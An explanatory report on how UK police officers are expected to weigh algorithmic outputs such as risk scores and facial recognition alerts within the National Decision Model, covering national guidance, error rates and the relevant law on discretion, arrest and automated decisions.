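# Using algorithmic outputs with professional judgement under the UK police National Decision Model

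## What is the National Decision Model, and what can an algorithm supply to it?

The National Decision Model (NDM) is the framework that police officers and staff in the United Kingdom use to make, explain and review decisions. It has five stages (information, assessment, powers and policy, options, and action and review) around a Code of Ethics. The College of Policing, the professional body for policing in England and Wales, published the official text, *National decision model*, on 23 October 2013 and last updated it in January 2024. The text is part of the College's Authorised Professional Practice (APP), the official guidance on police work.

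Officers work through the National Decision Model with whatever information they have, such as a call to the control room, a colleague's account or a person's record. Some now also have an algorithmic output, which means anything a computer system gives the officer, including a score, risk category, ranking, match alert or piece of text.

### Why the police adopted one model

*Guiding police decisions or falling short?* (Boulton, 2025) traces the model to 2008, when Sir Ronnie Flanagan, then Her Majesty's Chief Inspector of Constabulary, criticised the police for becoming "risk averse". The Association of Chief Police Officers (ACPO), which represented senior officers until 2015, and the National Policing Improvement Agency responded with a project on how police manage the risk of violence. Dr Mary Schollum, who led the project, drew on research about risk and on methods that officers already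 knew. Two chief constables, Adrian Lee and Brian Moore, then developed the NDM, and their fellow chief constables approved it in January 2011.

ACPO launched the NDM publicly that May. According to *ACPO launches decision model for all policing* (Lander, 2011), it replaced three models: the Conflict Management Model, which officers used for confrontations; SARA, a method for tackling recurring crime problems; and a values-based model. Lee called the new model "deliberately simple" and thought its centre was the biggest change, because it put the police mission, shared values and human rights into every stage. He also thought officers could use the model to defend a decision if harm followed, by naming the five stages and saying what they had considered at each.

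In its overview of the model, the College of Policing says that officers often have to decide on incomplete or contradictory information, and that some of the people they deal with try to mislead them, so some decisions will turn out badly. The College presents the model as a framework that helps officers make decisions and lets other people examine and challenge those decisions, during the event or later.

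The National Decision Model is meant for everyone in policing and for every decision. A constable can use it at a sudden fight, a team can use it to plan an operation, and a manager can use it for a non-operational matter. Police, fire and ambulance commanders share an adapted version, the joint decision model, at major incidents.

### The six elements

The College counts the Code of Ethics as an element, making six in total, and offers the mnemonic CIAPOAR to help officers remember them. The mnemonic has seven letters because "action and review" is one element with two letters.

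| Letter | Element | Examples of the official questions |
|---|---|---|
| C | Code of Ethics | "Could I explain my action or decision to the public?" |
| I | Information: gather information and intelligence | "What do I know so far?" "What do I not know?" |
| A | Assessment: assess threat and risk, and develop a working strategy | "How probable is the risk of harm?" "How serious would it be?" |
| P | Powers and policy | "What legislation might apply?" "Is there any research evidence?" |
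| O | Options: identify options and contingencies | Could you say that the decision was "proportionate, legitimate, necessary and ethical"? |
| A, R | Action and review | "What happened as a result of your decision?" |

The centre of the model has changed more than its stages. An early training manual, now among the papers of Scotland's Sheku Bayoh Inquiry (*Conflict Management*, 2024), places ACPO's Statement of Mission and Values there. That statement, dated July 2011, committed officers to "discretion, professional judgement and common sense". The College of Policing later replaced it with its own Code of Ethics. In October 2023 the College replaced the 2014 edition of the code with a new one, made up of ethical policing principles (courage, respect and empathy, and public service) and guidance on professional behaviour.

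Although the College lists the stages in order, officers can move back and forth between them. An officer who receives new information may go straight back to the assessment. After acting, the officer checks whether they got the result they wanted and, if the incident is still going on, goes through the stages again. Supervisors and investigators can later review the decision using a parallel set of questions about what information was available, which benefits and harms the officer weighed, and whether the officer had a good reason for any step outside policy.

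### Scotland and Northern Ireland

Police Scotland teaches the same five stages around a different code. Its training slides, *National Decision Model* (2013), teach students to explain the stages and describe the code's four obligations, which are integrity, fairness, respect and human rights. At the information stage, students must separate facts from what they can reasonably assume. Police Scotland's *Operational Safety Training* (2024) adds a routine for establishing the identity, capability and intent of anyone who may pose a threat.

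Police Scotland applies the NDM beyond confrontations. Its *Armed Policing Operations SOP* (standard operating procedure) opens with a notice that officers' decisions "in every situation" should be supported by the NDM and based on the force's values, and that officers may have to give a clear rationale. Police Scotland's *Code of Ethics for Policing in Scotland* commits each officer to accepting personal responsibility for their own actions and using discretion appropriately. The code has since been given a statutory basis. The Scottish Police Authority's *The Code of Ethics for Policing in Scotland* explains that a 2025 Act requires the Chief Constable to prepare and publish a code, and to involve the Authority in writing it.

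In Northern Ireland the model appears in the Chief Constable's policy on the use of force. The Police Service of Northern Ireland's conflict management manual (PSNI, 2022) describes the NDM as suitable for all decisions and places a "Code of Ethics" at its centre. Much of the wording matches the old ACPO manual. But the force has its own code, and the Northern Ireland Policing Board's *Consultation on Revised PSNI Code of Ethics 2025* (2025) sought views on a new version. Officers in Belfast, Glasgow and Leeds therefore go through much the same stages, but each follows a different ethical text.

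### What the model leaves to the officer

The NDM lists things to consider but has no rule for turning the answers into a decision. That step takes professional judgement, which is the reasoned use of training, experience and knowledge of the case where rules do not settle the matter. Under the PSNI manual, users also "decide for themselves what questions and considerations they apply at each stage". Boulton finds little research on whether the model improves decisions, and points out that it does not remove individual judgement, so two officers can follow the same stages and reach different results.

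Several passages in the guidance protect this freedom. The College of Policing accepts that officers in a fast-moving incident may be unable to think through each stage separately, and asks them to keep to the main purpose of acting with integrity to protect and serve the public. It also says that "it may be reasonable to act outside policy" if the officer has a good rationale, but it offers no such latitude on the law. It recognises that officers cannot record every decision. Unless a statute or a force's rules require a record, the officer decides whether to make one and how full it should be, in proportion to the seriousness of the incident.

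The manual in the Sheku Bayoh Inquiry's papers lists a "gut feeling" among the things that will affect how an officer handles a situation, and says the officer should work out what produced it. For example, a constable who feels uneasy about a man at a door should try to identify the cause, perhaps that he keeps a hand in his pocket, because the constable can assess that behaviour and explain it to somebody else.

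The same manual sets out ten principles on risk, which the PSNI also publishes. Under these principles, willingness to decide under uncertainty is a core requirement of the job. Officers should weigh the value and likelihood of the possible benefits against the seriousness and likelihood of the possible harms. Since nobody can prevent all harm, reviewers should judge a risk decision by the quality of the decision making, not by its outcome. The standard is what a body of officers of similar rank, specialism and experience would have done in the same circumstances. The principles do not cover how an officer's estimate of risk should compare with a machine's.

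In return, the organisation will support decision makers who can show that they assessed and managed their decisions reasonably in the circumstances at the time. The College of Policing adds, "This support applies even where harm results from those decisions and actions." This answers Flanagan's complaint, since officers who expect blame for every bad outcome will avoid risk. But the support depends on the officer's own reasoning. On a plain reading, an officer who acted on a mistaken risk score would need to show that they had made a reasonable assessment of which the score was one part, and could not rely on the score alone.

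### What an algorithm can supply

The College of Policing's page on the NDM, in a copy of June 2026, does not mention algorithms. The closest it comes is a question for reviewers about which threat and risk assessment methods, if any, the officer used. Guidance on data and analytics does refer to the NDM. The College's *Data ethics* (2025) lists it among the documents that officers and staff should take into account when they handle data. *Ethical Decision-Making Guidance for Police Use of Data Analytics* (2021), from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, treats the NDM and the Code of Ethics as the key reference points for ethical decisions in policing.

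The College of Policing's *Data-driven technologies* (2025) defines an algorithm as a set of rules that, if followed, produces the intended result. Data-driven technology (DDT) is the College's wider term for technology that processes digitised data to inform policing decisions, and it includes artificial intelligence. The form of the result is what matters to the officer who receives it.

An algorithm's output may be a risk score or a risk category. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, names domestic abuse risk assessment tools among the uses of AI in British policing. A tool of this sort might use police records about a couple to predict how likely it is that someone will come to harm, and return a number or a band such as "high".

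A ranking puts people, places or cases in order. ITPro's *UK police warn of bias in AI tools* describes software that predicts crime hot spots and recommends where the police should send officers. A sergeant with one spare patrol would use such predictions as a ranking to decide which street to send it to first. But a ranking only compares the streets with each other, so on a quiet night even the top street may be unlikely to see any crime.

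In live facial recognition, software compares the faces of people who pass a camera with images on a police watchlist, and alerts an officer when two faces look similar enough. The alert indicates a person's possible identity, not what they are doing or about to do. The officer can often check the match on the spot by talking to the person.

The fourth form is generated text, such as a machine-written summary of a long case file. It is harder to recognise as an output because it reads like something a colleague wrote, and it may contain many separate claims, only some of them right. In a review from summer 2025 or later, techUK found no confirmed operational use of generative AI by the police, though this does not rule out trials.

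In each of these examples the system gives advice, which an officer considers along with everything else before deciding. An automated decision takes effect without anyone deciding, as would happen if software closed a burglary report because of a low score and nobody read the report. Under the College of Policing's *Data ethics principles*, a human, usually called the human in the loop, makes the final decision wherever it may affect people. Even when a system only advises, somebody has to choose which results reach the officer, and that choice can settle a good deal before the officer decides.

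### Thresholds, errors and base rates

That choice usually takes the form of a threshold, the cut-off at which a system raises an alert or moves a case into a higher category. For facial recognition, the College uses the term "similarity threshold" for the point at which a comparison of two images triggers an alert. People can adjust this threshold, and the College asks those who run a project to record the setting and the reasons for it. The officer on the street normally has no say in the setting.

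Wherever the threshold is set, the system will make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a case it flags wrongly, such as an alert that picks out a stranger or a "high" rating for a man who never hurts anyone. A false negative is a case it fails to flag even though the event occurs or the person is on the watchlist. With the same tool and data, a stricter threshold generally produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Which mistake is worse depends on the decision. A wrong alert may lead officers to stop an innocent person, while a missed case of domestic abuse may leave a victim without protection.

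Officers using facial recognition tend to discover a false positive when they speak to the person, but a false negative produces no alert for them to check. Risk scores are even harder to judge by results. If the police intervene after a high score and no violence follows, the score may have been wrong, or the intervention may have prevented the violence.

The base rate is how common the predicted event is among all the cases the system assesses. When the event is rare, a tool that is right about most people can still produce more wrong flags than correct ones, because there are far more people it could flag wrongly. The share of flags that are correct also changes when a force uses the tool on a group or in an area where the event is more or less common. An officer who knows only that the tool is "accurate" therefore cannot tell how far to trust a particular flag.

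At the NDM's information stage officers ask what they know, and at the assessment stage they ask how probable harm is. A risk score can seem to settle the second question within seconds, even though the officer may be unable to see which records went into it, how old they were, where the threshold lay or how often similar scores had proved wrong. An officer can look for the cause of a gut feeling or question a colleague who gives a warning, but can do neither with a bare score. Police Professional's *Who governs the algorithm?*, a commentary in the trade press, calls for AI systems that are easy to interpret and outputs that operational officers understand. Where a system falls short of that, the officer has an estimate of the danger without the reasons for it, but must still be able to explain to the public what they decided and why.

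## What does national guidance ask of officers who use an algorithm?

Six national documents are relevant to officers in England and Wales who receive an algorithmic output. The College of Policing published three of them on 17 June 2025: the Data ethics APP, the Data-driven technologies APP and a practical guide, *Building AI-enabled tools and systems*. The other three come from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which brings together the heads of UK police forces: a covenant on artificial intelligence, an AI Playbook and a Responsible AI checklist. All six are guidance or statements of principle, not legislation. Most of the College's text is for the people who choose, test and run a system, and it only occasionally mentions the officer who has to act on the result.

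### Who the documents are for

| Document | Main readers | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Data ethics APP | Chief officers, data specialists, project leads, and all officers, staff and volunteers who use data in their role | Official professional practice |
| Data-driven technologies APP | Chief officers and project leads | Official professional practice, which forces follow more or less fully depending on the risk |
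| *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* | Project leads | Practical guidance with no new obligations |
| AI covenant | Everyone who develops or uses AI in policing | Principles that need "due regard" |
| AI Playbook | Forces adopting AI | Companion to the College's guide |
| Responsible AI checklist | Forces assessing a tool | Recommended by the College |

The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing* is the oldest of the six. All NPCC members endorsed it on 28 September 2023, and it applies to users as well as developers. According to the summary in UKAuthority's news report *Police adviser publishes principles for use of AI*, its principles are that police use of AI should be lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. Chief constables and police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee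 forces, must ensure that people follow them. According to the College of Policing's *Deciding when to use AI* (2025), the Data ethics APP incorporates the covenant, so an officer who follows the APP should also be following the covenant.

The NPCC and PROBabLE Futures, a publicly funded research project, jointly produced the checklist. The College of Policing's *Selecting and working with suppliers* (2025) recommends it to forces for checking whether a tool, or a particular use of it, is responsible. The Society of Evidence Based Policing's *Beyond Responsible AI* describes it as increasingly a condition of funding, and says that it covers whether a tool is technically valid and supports accurate and relevant decisions. An officer would normally encounter the checklist only through its effect on which tools the force buys.

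Only one of the College of Policing's three documents, the Data ethics APP, has ordinary officers among its main readers. The College describes the Data-driven technologies APP only as "of interest to" those who use the tools, and says it does not give specific guidance on individual technologies. The College's clearest instructions to officers are in its guide for project leads, which a response officer has little reason to open. Most officers will see these instructions only if their force repeats them in its own procedures and training.

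The text of the APPs seems not to have changed. On 21 July 2026 the Data ethics APP still showed only its June 2025 date, as did the College of Policing's *Introduction* (2025) to the Data-driven technologies APP on 5 July. But PoliceAI, a national centre hosted by the College, now shares the work of writing guidance. It launched in June 2026 under Alex Murray, who had led the National Police Chiefs' Council's (NPCC) work on AI. The NPCC's launch announcement, *New AI centre to free up frontline time*, promised safeguards to keep human judgement central. A government factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), makes PoliceAI responsible for maintaining and publishing guidance on AI, while other teams at the College continue to lead on APPs. The factsheet also rules out any role for PoliceAI in operational decisions on a model's output.

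### What the officer has to do

Under the Data ethics APP, an officer's first duty is to make the final decision wherever it may affect people. This covers nearly everything an operational officer does with an output, from stopping someone in the street to choosing which victim to visit first. The College of Policing adds in its AI guide that the human should decide while aware of the AI's "risks and limitations".

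The College of Policing is less clear about what it means by a human in the loop. The principles in its Data ethics APP use the term for the person who makes the final decision, but the definitions in the same APP use it for "the process of combining machine and human intelligence to inform decision making". The second meaning would cover an analyst who glances over a list of scores and passes it to somebody else. A force that based its procedures on the definition alone could put a human into the process without giving that person the decision, although this would still breach the principle.

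The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025), a page of the AI guide, has the fullest account of what an officer should know. Officers need to know how to use the tool in line with force policy and understand its risks and limits so that they do not rely on it too much. They should also know which data its outputs come from and "the associations and correlations it makes". The College wants officers to use this knowledge to decide what to do with an output and to explain the decision afterwards.

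That is a demanding standard. If a tool puts a man in the "high" band for domestic abuse, an officer meeting the standard would need to know whether the tool uses convictions, arrests or calls to the police, and roughly which of these raise the score. If repeated calls raise it, a low score may only mean that the victim has stopped calling. An officer who knew only the band would not know to ask her about this, and would struggle to explain later why the rating had deserved any weight.

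With some machine-learning systems, nobody can list all the correlations behind a score, so the duty can probably only require officers to know the main kinds of data used and the main known weaknesses. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation accepted in 2021 that a tool known to be accurate might be a better choice than a less accurate one that was easier to explain. A force can reasonably choose the more accurate tool when it buys a system, but its officers may then find their decisions harder to explain, as the College still expects them to do.

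When an algorithm's output conflicts with an officer's own assessment, the College of Policing leaves the decision to professional judgement. On its monitoring page, the College says that officers use their judgement "on when to follow or depart from what AI recommends". Its *Appendix 2* (2025) repeats the instruction in the entry on officers and staff. The wording contains no presumption in favour of the tool and does not require a stronger reason to depart from a recommendation than to follow it. On this reading, officers use their judgement as much when they follow a score as when they reject it, and should be able to give reasons in either case.

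Officers remain personally responsible for how they use AI, even when their force has trained them well and written good procedures. They are still bound by the law, professional standards and the Code of Ethics.

In August 2026 the College of Policing addressed officers directly in a new e-learning course on Microsoft Copilot, a text-generating assistant available to forces under a national agreement. *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) sums up the course as "Use. Check. Own." Users should check the source, sense and likely impact of any content before they rely on it, and they remain accountable for what they produce with it. The one firm prohibition is that officers may not use Copilot on material that forms part of the evidential process without specific approval. The course takes about ten minutes and is easier to remember than the 2025 guidance, but it covers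 a general writing and research tool. An officer with a risk score would need to know other things, such as the error rate.

### What the force has to provide

The force has to provide nearly everything the officer needs to know. Chief constables are responsible for the technologies they buy and authorise, including their safety and integrity, and the College of Policing expects them to satisfy themselves that each operational setting has a clear decision-making process. They can take advice, but the College's *Governance* page leaves the decision to deploy with them, even after independent scrutiny.

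Part of the force's work is to decide who the human in the loop will be. For each technology, the project lead draws up a privacy and data governance policy. Under the College of Policing's introduction, this policy lists the people who authorised the tool, sets out how, when and where others may use it and, "where appropriate", gives the role or roles that act on the output. The College also has the project lead answer the question "How will outputs be actioned?" before the tool goes live. From a good answer, a control room sergeant would know whether a high score is a prompt to read the file, a reason to send somebody or only background.

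The force also has to set the level of human oversight for each tool. The College gives forces a lot of discretion, since the monitoring page has no scale of levels and no examples. One force could require a second person to look at every "high" rating while another left the same rating to a single officer, and both could claim to have followed the guidance. The College also wants forces to write operating procedures for every AI system they introduce, and these would then differ too.

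The College of Policing is less strict about training. It considers it "advisable" that all officers and staff acquire basic AI literacy, and points them to its e-learning. It also suggests that designers put reminders into the tool, such as a disclaimer beside an AI-generated answer warning that the answer may be unreliable, incomplete or biased. Such a disclaimer is easy to add, but if it appears beside every answer, it cannot help officers tell which answers to doubt.

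The College of Policing's guidance is most detailed on evaluation. The College wants forces to test a tool on historical data first and then in real operations. The tests should show that the tool is accurate for its purpose and that it either works better than existing methods or gives the police a new capability. A technical evaluation usually checks for false positives and false negatives, a process evaluation examines how the tool works in practice, and an outcome evaluation measures whether the project had any benefit. The College warns that some tools do well in testing but then fail in operational use.

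The College advises forces to appoint a product manager to monitor the tool for drift after launch. Drift happens when new data come to differ from the data the tool was trained on, or when the patterns it learned stop holding. For example, if the police change how they record harassment, a tool built on older records might slowly become less accurate without any visible fault. Forces should set performance limits in advance and have people review and retest the tool if it breaches them. A senior person must have the power to halt its use.

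This testing should produce facts an officer needs, such as how often a "high" rating is wrong. The College of Policing's *Appendix* (2025) to the Data ethics APP includes "What is the error rate?" among its questions for forces putting the principles into practice, but neither the College's page on deployment nor its page on monitoring expressly tells a force to pass the error rate on to the officers who use the tool. Officers would find it hard to understand a tool's limits without the error rate, so a force that takes their duties seriously would have to share it anyway.

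The force must also give users a way to raise concerns, and have a process for escalating complaints from inside and outside the organisation. An officer who repeatedly sees the tool rate the wrong people as dangerous should therefore have someone to tell. The College lets each force decide who that person is and how quickly they must respond.

### How the guidance relates to the National Decision Model

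Guidance from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation connected the two more closely in 2021. No Act specifically governed police data analytics at the time, and the Centre wanted to give forces in England and Wales one standard process. Its guidance called the NDM and the Code of Ethics the key reference points for ethical decisions, and told forces to read its advice together with the ten principles on risk. It also recommended ALGO-CARE, a set of questions for forces considering machine learning.

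Even so, the Centre took the stages of its process from the government's standard method for running software projects, not from the NDM. The stages are problem identification, design, development, testing and deployment. At the design stage, for instance, the team has to say whether the tool will make decisions automatically or inform decisions by officers and staff. The team can answer that without considering what an officer would do with the result at the assessment stage of the NDM, or at any other.

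The College reused much of this work. It adapted the Centre's flow chart for the Data-driven technologies APP, and its advice on internal working groups follows the Centre's closely. But it gave the NDM less prominence. The Data ethics APP includes the NDM in a list of seven items of guidance to take into account, and does not sort its principles or supporting questions by NDM stage. The overview, introduction and deployment page of the Data-driven technologies APP do not mention the NDM, and neither do the AI guide's overview or its pages on when to use AI, monitoring and roles. The College's NDM page does not mention algorithms either, so the list in the Data ethics APP is almost the only link between the NDM and the College's guidance on algorithms.

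For each main step of deployment, the College gives project leads an objective, a decision maker, questions to answer before going further, people to ask for advice and documents to complete. The officer who receives the output has nothing comparable. One officer might therefore treat a score as information to check, while another might take it as a finished assessment of the risk, and no passage in the APPs settles which is right. There is a case for keeping the guidance for officers general, since the NDM already applies to every police decision and a detailed account of how a risk score fits into it could go out of date as the tools change. But the College did not think general principles were enough for project leads.

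### Objections to the drafts

The College of Policing consulted on drafts of both APPs until 11 October 2024, according to its *Ethical use of data and technologies guidance*. Two of the responses are relevant to the officer's position. One came from StopWatch, a group that scrutinises stop and search. The other came from Open University researchers, who summarised it in the Centre for Protecting Women Online's *CPWO responds to the College of Policing consultation on data ethics*.

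StopWatch's main concern was the data. The police stop and record people from some communities more than others, so those communities are over-represented in police records, and an algorithm trained on these records will reproduce the bias. The draft acknowledged that the data were "potentially" unrepresentative. StopWatch objected that the draft offered no remedy, and that neither a transparency report nor an evaluation would be one. It also wanted to ban uses of digital forensics, including facial recognition and automatic number plate recognition, that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights.

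The published text partly answers the first objection. Under the Data ethics APP, processes must not discriminate, and forces should base them on robust evidence and make people aware of possible bias. The College of Policing also wants forces to routinely collect and publish data on how a technology affects equality and human rights. These measures can reveal unfair results after a tool is in use, but they do not correct the records that produced them. An officer could follow all the College's advice and still receive a score that is too high for a man whose neighbourhood the police have always watched more closely. StopWatch's objection therefore still has weight, although it is hard to see what the College could add to an APP that would correct decades of police records.

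The College did not adopt the ban. Its introduction treats controversy over a technology as a reason for a force to follow the APP more fully, and the AI guide describes live facial recognition as a high-risk use that needs expert legal advice.

The Open University researchers Ksenia Bakina and Angel Pavon-Perez argued that the draft Data ethics APP left the decision to a person without explaining what would stop that person from taking the technology's advice "at face value". They cited a case in Spain in which police relied on an algorithm's score for the likelihood of further abuse and sent a woman home without extra protection. Her husband then murdered her. They also feared that the person making the decision might not notice bias in the tool.

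The published Data ethics APP is as thin on this point as they said the draft was. The College of Policing states in three sentences that the human decides, not the technology, and gives no steps for ensuring this. The AI guide adds on-screen disclaimers, a warning about over-reliance and an expectation that officers know the source data. These might help an officer to think independently, but they do not give a supervisor any way to check whether the officer has done so. PROBabLE Futures, the group that worked with the NPCC on the checklist, includes "The (Questionable) Effectiveness of Human Oversight" among the themes of *LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy brief on language models in policing.

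Bakina and Pavon-Perez had several other complaints, and the published text meets them unevenly:

- They found it unclear who would answer for unfair decisions. The AI guide now makes chief constables accountable for the technology and officers responsible for how they use it, although it does not explain how to divide the blame when an officer reasonably trusts a faulty tool.
- They thought the drafts left too much to each force, and gave as an example the test that a tool should be "robust, accurate and effective". The College kept that wording. PoliceAI may bring more consistency, since the government wants it to test tools centrally and run a public register that every chief constable will have to complete.
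- They asked for a strong system of redress for people on the receiving end. The published APP provides for a complaints process that the public can use, but it does not say that a complaint could lead anyone to reconsider the decision about that person.
- They asked for separate assessments of the impact on women and on children. The College's list includes assessments for equality, human rights, data protection and the community, but neither of those two.

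### What happens when the officer disagrees

The College tells officers to use their judgement on whether to follow or depart from an output. The Data ethics APP, the AI guide's pages on monitoring and roles, and the Data-driven technologies APP's advice on governance and deployment contain no procedure for disagreement between an officer and a tool. Researchers had called for such a procedure in 2018. These texts don't explain whether an officer who thinks a score is wrong should tell a supervisor before departing from it, whether the officer should write down the reason, or who decides when the supervisor prefers to follow the score.

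A force must give users a way to raise concerns, but those concerns go to the people who look after the tool. Suppose an officer reads a "medium" rating for a violent former partner and believes it is far too low. Reporting it might lead to new tests in a few weeks, but she has to decide tonight whether to find the victim somewhere safe to stay. The NDM would let her act on her own assessment and record it in proportion to the seriousness of the case. A force could also write a rule on disagreement into its own operating procedure. The government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* expects such procedures to set out appropriate use.

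The lack of a procedure also limits what the force can learn. The College of Policing requires logs of each deployment, including commanders' and operators' logs, but does not ask them to note when an officer went against an output. A force that kept only the required logs could find out how often its tool was wrong, but not how often its officers had spotted the mistake or overruled the tool when it was right.

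## What does the law require the human decision maker to do?

An officer who acts on an algorithmic output must satisfy the same law as one who acts on a phone call. Green (2024), in *Consciousness over Code*, found no legal framework that specifically governs automated decision-making systems in policing, so the courts would have to apply older rules to them. The most important rules depend on the decision. Public law controls how a sergeant uses her discretion when she chooses which victim to visit first. A constable making an arrest also needs reasonable suspicion. Data protection law adds further duties if the software has in effect made the decision.

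### Using a discretion personally

In a judicial review, a judge applies public law to ask whether a public body's decision was lawful, which is a narrower question than whether it was right. When the law gives a discretion to a particular person, that person must normally exercise it personally. The Court of Appeal said in *The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v Mohamed Raissi* (2008) that the discretion to arrest belongs to the constable who is deciding whether to arrest, and not to superior officers. If a chief inspector cannot take that decision for a constable, it is hard to see how software could. An officer who adopts every "high" rating without opening the file has arguably handed the decision over, even though her name is on the form.

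A force may adopt a policy on how officers should respond to a score, but the policy must not be so rigid that officers ignore the facts of an unusual case. Lawyers call such rigidity fettering a discretion. Suppose a force tells custody sergeants to refuse a rehabilitation scheme to anyone with a "high" score, and a sergeant refuses a man whose convictions are all fifteen years old and will not listen to what has changed since. The sergeant has probably acted unlawfully, even if the score is accurate. Software can have a similar effect without any written rule. If officers can accept a rating with one click but need an inspector's approval to depart from it, busy officers may stop doing so. That arrangement would help a claimant who alleged fettering, though it would not necessarily be unlawful, because officers could still get approval.

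Judges also look at what the officer took into account. In *Parker v The Chief Constable of Essex Police* (2017), the High Court judge asked whether an officer considered material he should have left out, or left out material he should have considered. An officer who relies only on a domestic abuse rating leaves out what the victim said that evening, which the tool may never have received. If an officer cannot find out what went into the rating, she may be relying on something irrelevant without knowing it.

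There is a reasonable argument that algorithms make police decisions more lawful. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment Policing Models*, Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2017) studied a tool that Durham Constabulary used to assess the risk of reoffending. They hoped such tools could make decisions more consistent and evidence-based, and they described traditional decision-making as "clouded". One of the four worked for the force, but the legal argument does not depend on how well the Durham tool performed. If two sergeants treat similar people very differently, their decisions are difficult to defend in court, and a shared starting point may reduce such differences.

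A tool can also find relevant material that officers would otherwise miss. Oswald and Grace (2016), in *Intelligence, policing and the use of algorithmic analysis*, cite the police inspectorate's finding that police never linked their intelligence from four separate investigations into the broadcaster Jimmy Savile. Software that linked it would have given each investigator clearly relevant information. On this view, an officer who refuses to look at a relevant output may also breach public law.

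This argument works for a tool that officers actually treat as advice. Whether they do is a question of fact that the label "advisory" does not settle. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, consider how courts should deal with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The issue arises because many government systems are only partly automated, and the person who nominally makes the decision may add very little to it.

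Green tests the rules on delegation and fettering against real examples of police use, and concludes that the courts still have important questions to answer. They would have to decide whether and how a machine can act as an adviser, how strictly officers may apply its results, and what follows if the results are biased. Oswald and colleagues suggest a compromise for unproven tools, which they call "experimental" proportionality. Forces could use such a tool in a controlled way for a limited time, but would not use algorithms at all for some decisions, because the effect on individuals and society is too great.

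In Parker, the judge noted that the person arrested has the burden of proving this kind of error. Someone who never learns that a score existed can hardly prove that an officer gave it too much weight. *The Inscrutable Code*, an article on automated government, proposes audits of algorithms as part of the duty of candour, which requires public bodies to be open with the court in a judicial review. Without audits or a similar check, a judge may have only the officer's account of how much the score mattered.

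### Reasonable suspicion

The police must prove that an arrest was lawful. In England and Wales, section 24 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) allows a constable who reasonably suspects that an offence has been committed to arrest anyone they reasonably suspect of committing it. The constable must also have reasonable grounds for believing that the arrest is necessary, and not just convenient, for one of the reasons listed in the Act. *PACE Code G 2012* is the code of practice on this power. The Northern Ireland Department of Justice's *PACE Code G* (2026) also requires both suspected involvement in an offence and necessity. Scotland has its own legislation on arrest.

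The leading case on suspicion is the House of Lords' *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996). A constable arrested Mr O'Hara in connection with a murder after a superior officer had briefed him and ordered the arrest. The Chief Constable argued that the order alone gave the constable reasonable suspicion. The judges unanimously rejected this argument but still found the arrest lawful, because the trial judge had been entitled to infer that the briefing contained some further detail.

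Under O'Hara, the officer must genuinely suspect the person, and the information in the officer's own mind at the time must give reasonable grounds for the suspicion. Facts that only a colleague knows do not count. In Parker, Essex Police had briefed a detective to arrest the entertainer Michael Barrymore (legal name Michael Parker), but she was delayed in traffic and another constable arrested him. The force eventually had to accept that the arrest was unlawful.

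In the Raissi case, a detective arrested the brother of a terrorism suspect ten days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that it does not help an officer to say that his superior probably had other grounds and did not mention them. This is a problem for an officer who has only an algorithm's score, because saying that the score must have a sound basis is much the same defence.

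The questions the High Court listed in Parker show how far an algorithmic output could help an officer reach a decision. Parker did not involve an algorithm, so the answers below are inferences from the case law and the statute.

| What the court asks about an arrest | A risk score alone | A facial recognition match alone |
|---|---|---|
| Did the officer reasonably suspect that someone had committed an offence? | No, because the score predicts future behaviour | Only if the officer knows of an offence linked to the watchlist entry |
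| Did the officer reasonably suspect this person of committing it? | No, because a tendency to offend does not connect anyone to a particular crime | Possibly, if the match is reliable enough |
| Did the officer reasonably believe that the arrest was necessary? | It might help, for example where the reason is to protect a vulnerable person | No, because a match concerns identity |

Section 24 also allows the arrest of someone whom the officer reasonably suspects to be "about to commit an offence". A predictive tool's forecast that a man is likely to offend within two years gives no reason to think that he is about to do so tonight.

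There is a stronger case for relying on a match than on an order, because a match gives the officer a fact to consider, namely that the software rated two faces as similar. The courts also set a low threshold for suspicion. In a 1970 case, Lord Devlin described suspicion as a state of mind in which a person could say "I suspect but I cannot prove". An officer may rely on hearsay, or even an anonymous tip, and the arrest can be lawful even if the information later proves wrong. The Court of Appeal in Raissi also mentioned an earlier case in which police arrested several suspects although only one of them could have committed the offence. That suggests an alert need not be right more than half the time before an officer can act on it.

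The argument against relying on a match comes from Lord Hope's speech in O'Hara. He said that whether information gives reasonable grounds depends on its source and context. Police have long graded intelligence for reliability, and an officer can say something about an informant's record, but can say little about the software's record without knowing how often its alerts are wrong. If almost every alert of that kind picked out the wrong person, a reasonable observer would probably not share the officer's suspicion. The error rate therefore matters legally, and a force that does not share it with its officers may leave them with arrests they cannot justify.

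*Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) codes of practice* lists a separate code, Code A of 2023, for searches of people and vehicles before arrest. Lord Hope treated powers of search and arrest together when he described what a constable must know, so similar reasoning should apply wherever a search power depends on reasonable suspicion. A ranking of streets by predicted crime may justify sending a patrol to a street, but it would be a poor basis for such a search because it contains no information about the particular person being searched.

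There seems to be no reported UK judgment on whether an algorithmic output alone can give reasonable grounds. Oswald and Grace raised the question in 2016 but did not answer it. They drew on an American debate about whether courts would accept a machine's finding as long as it was not the sole justification for a search. Until a court rules, an officer is much safer if she also has at least one other fact that she has checked herself.

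### When the law treats a decision as automated

Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 governs personal data that the police process for law enforcement. Under the old section 49 of *Part 3 Law enforcement processing* (2018), a force could not take a significant decision about someone solely by automated means unless the law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that general ban with sections 50A to 50D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Forces may now take such decisions if they have safeguards in place, but stricter rules apply to sensitive data.

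A decision is significant if it has an adverse legal effect on the person or a similarly significant adverse effect. An automated refusal to send help to a victim could qualify, since the person harmed need not be a suspect. A decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a force cannot avoid these rules merely by having an officer press a button.

For any decision that is both significant and solely automated, the force must have measures that:

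- give the person information about the decision;
- let the person make representations about it;
- let the person obtain human intervention;
- let the person contest it.

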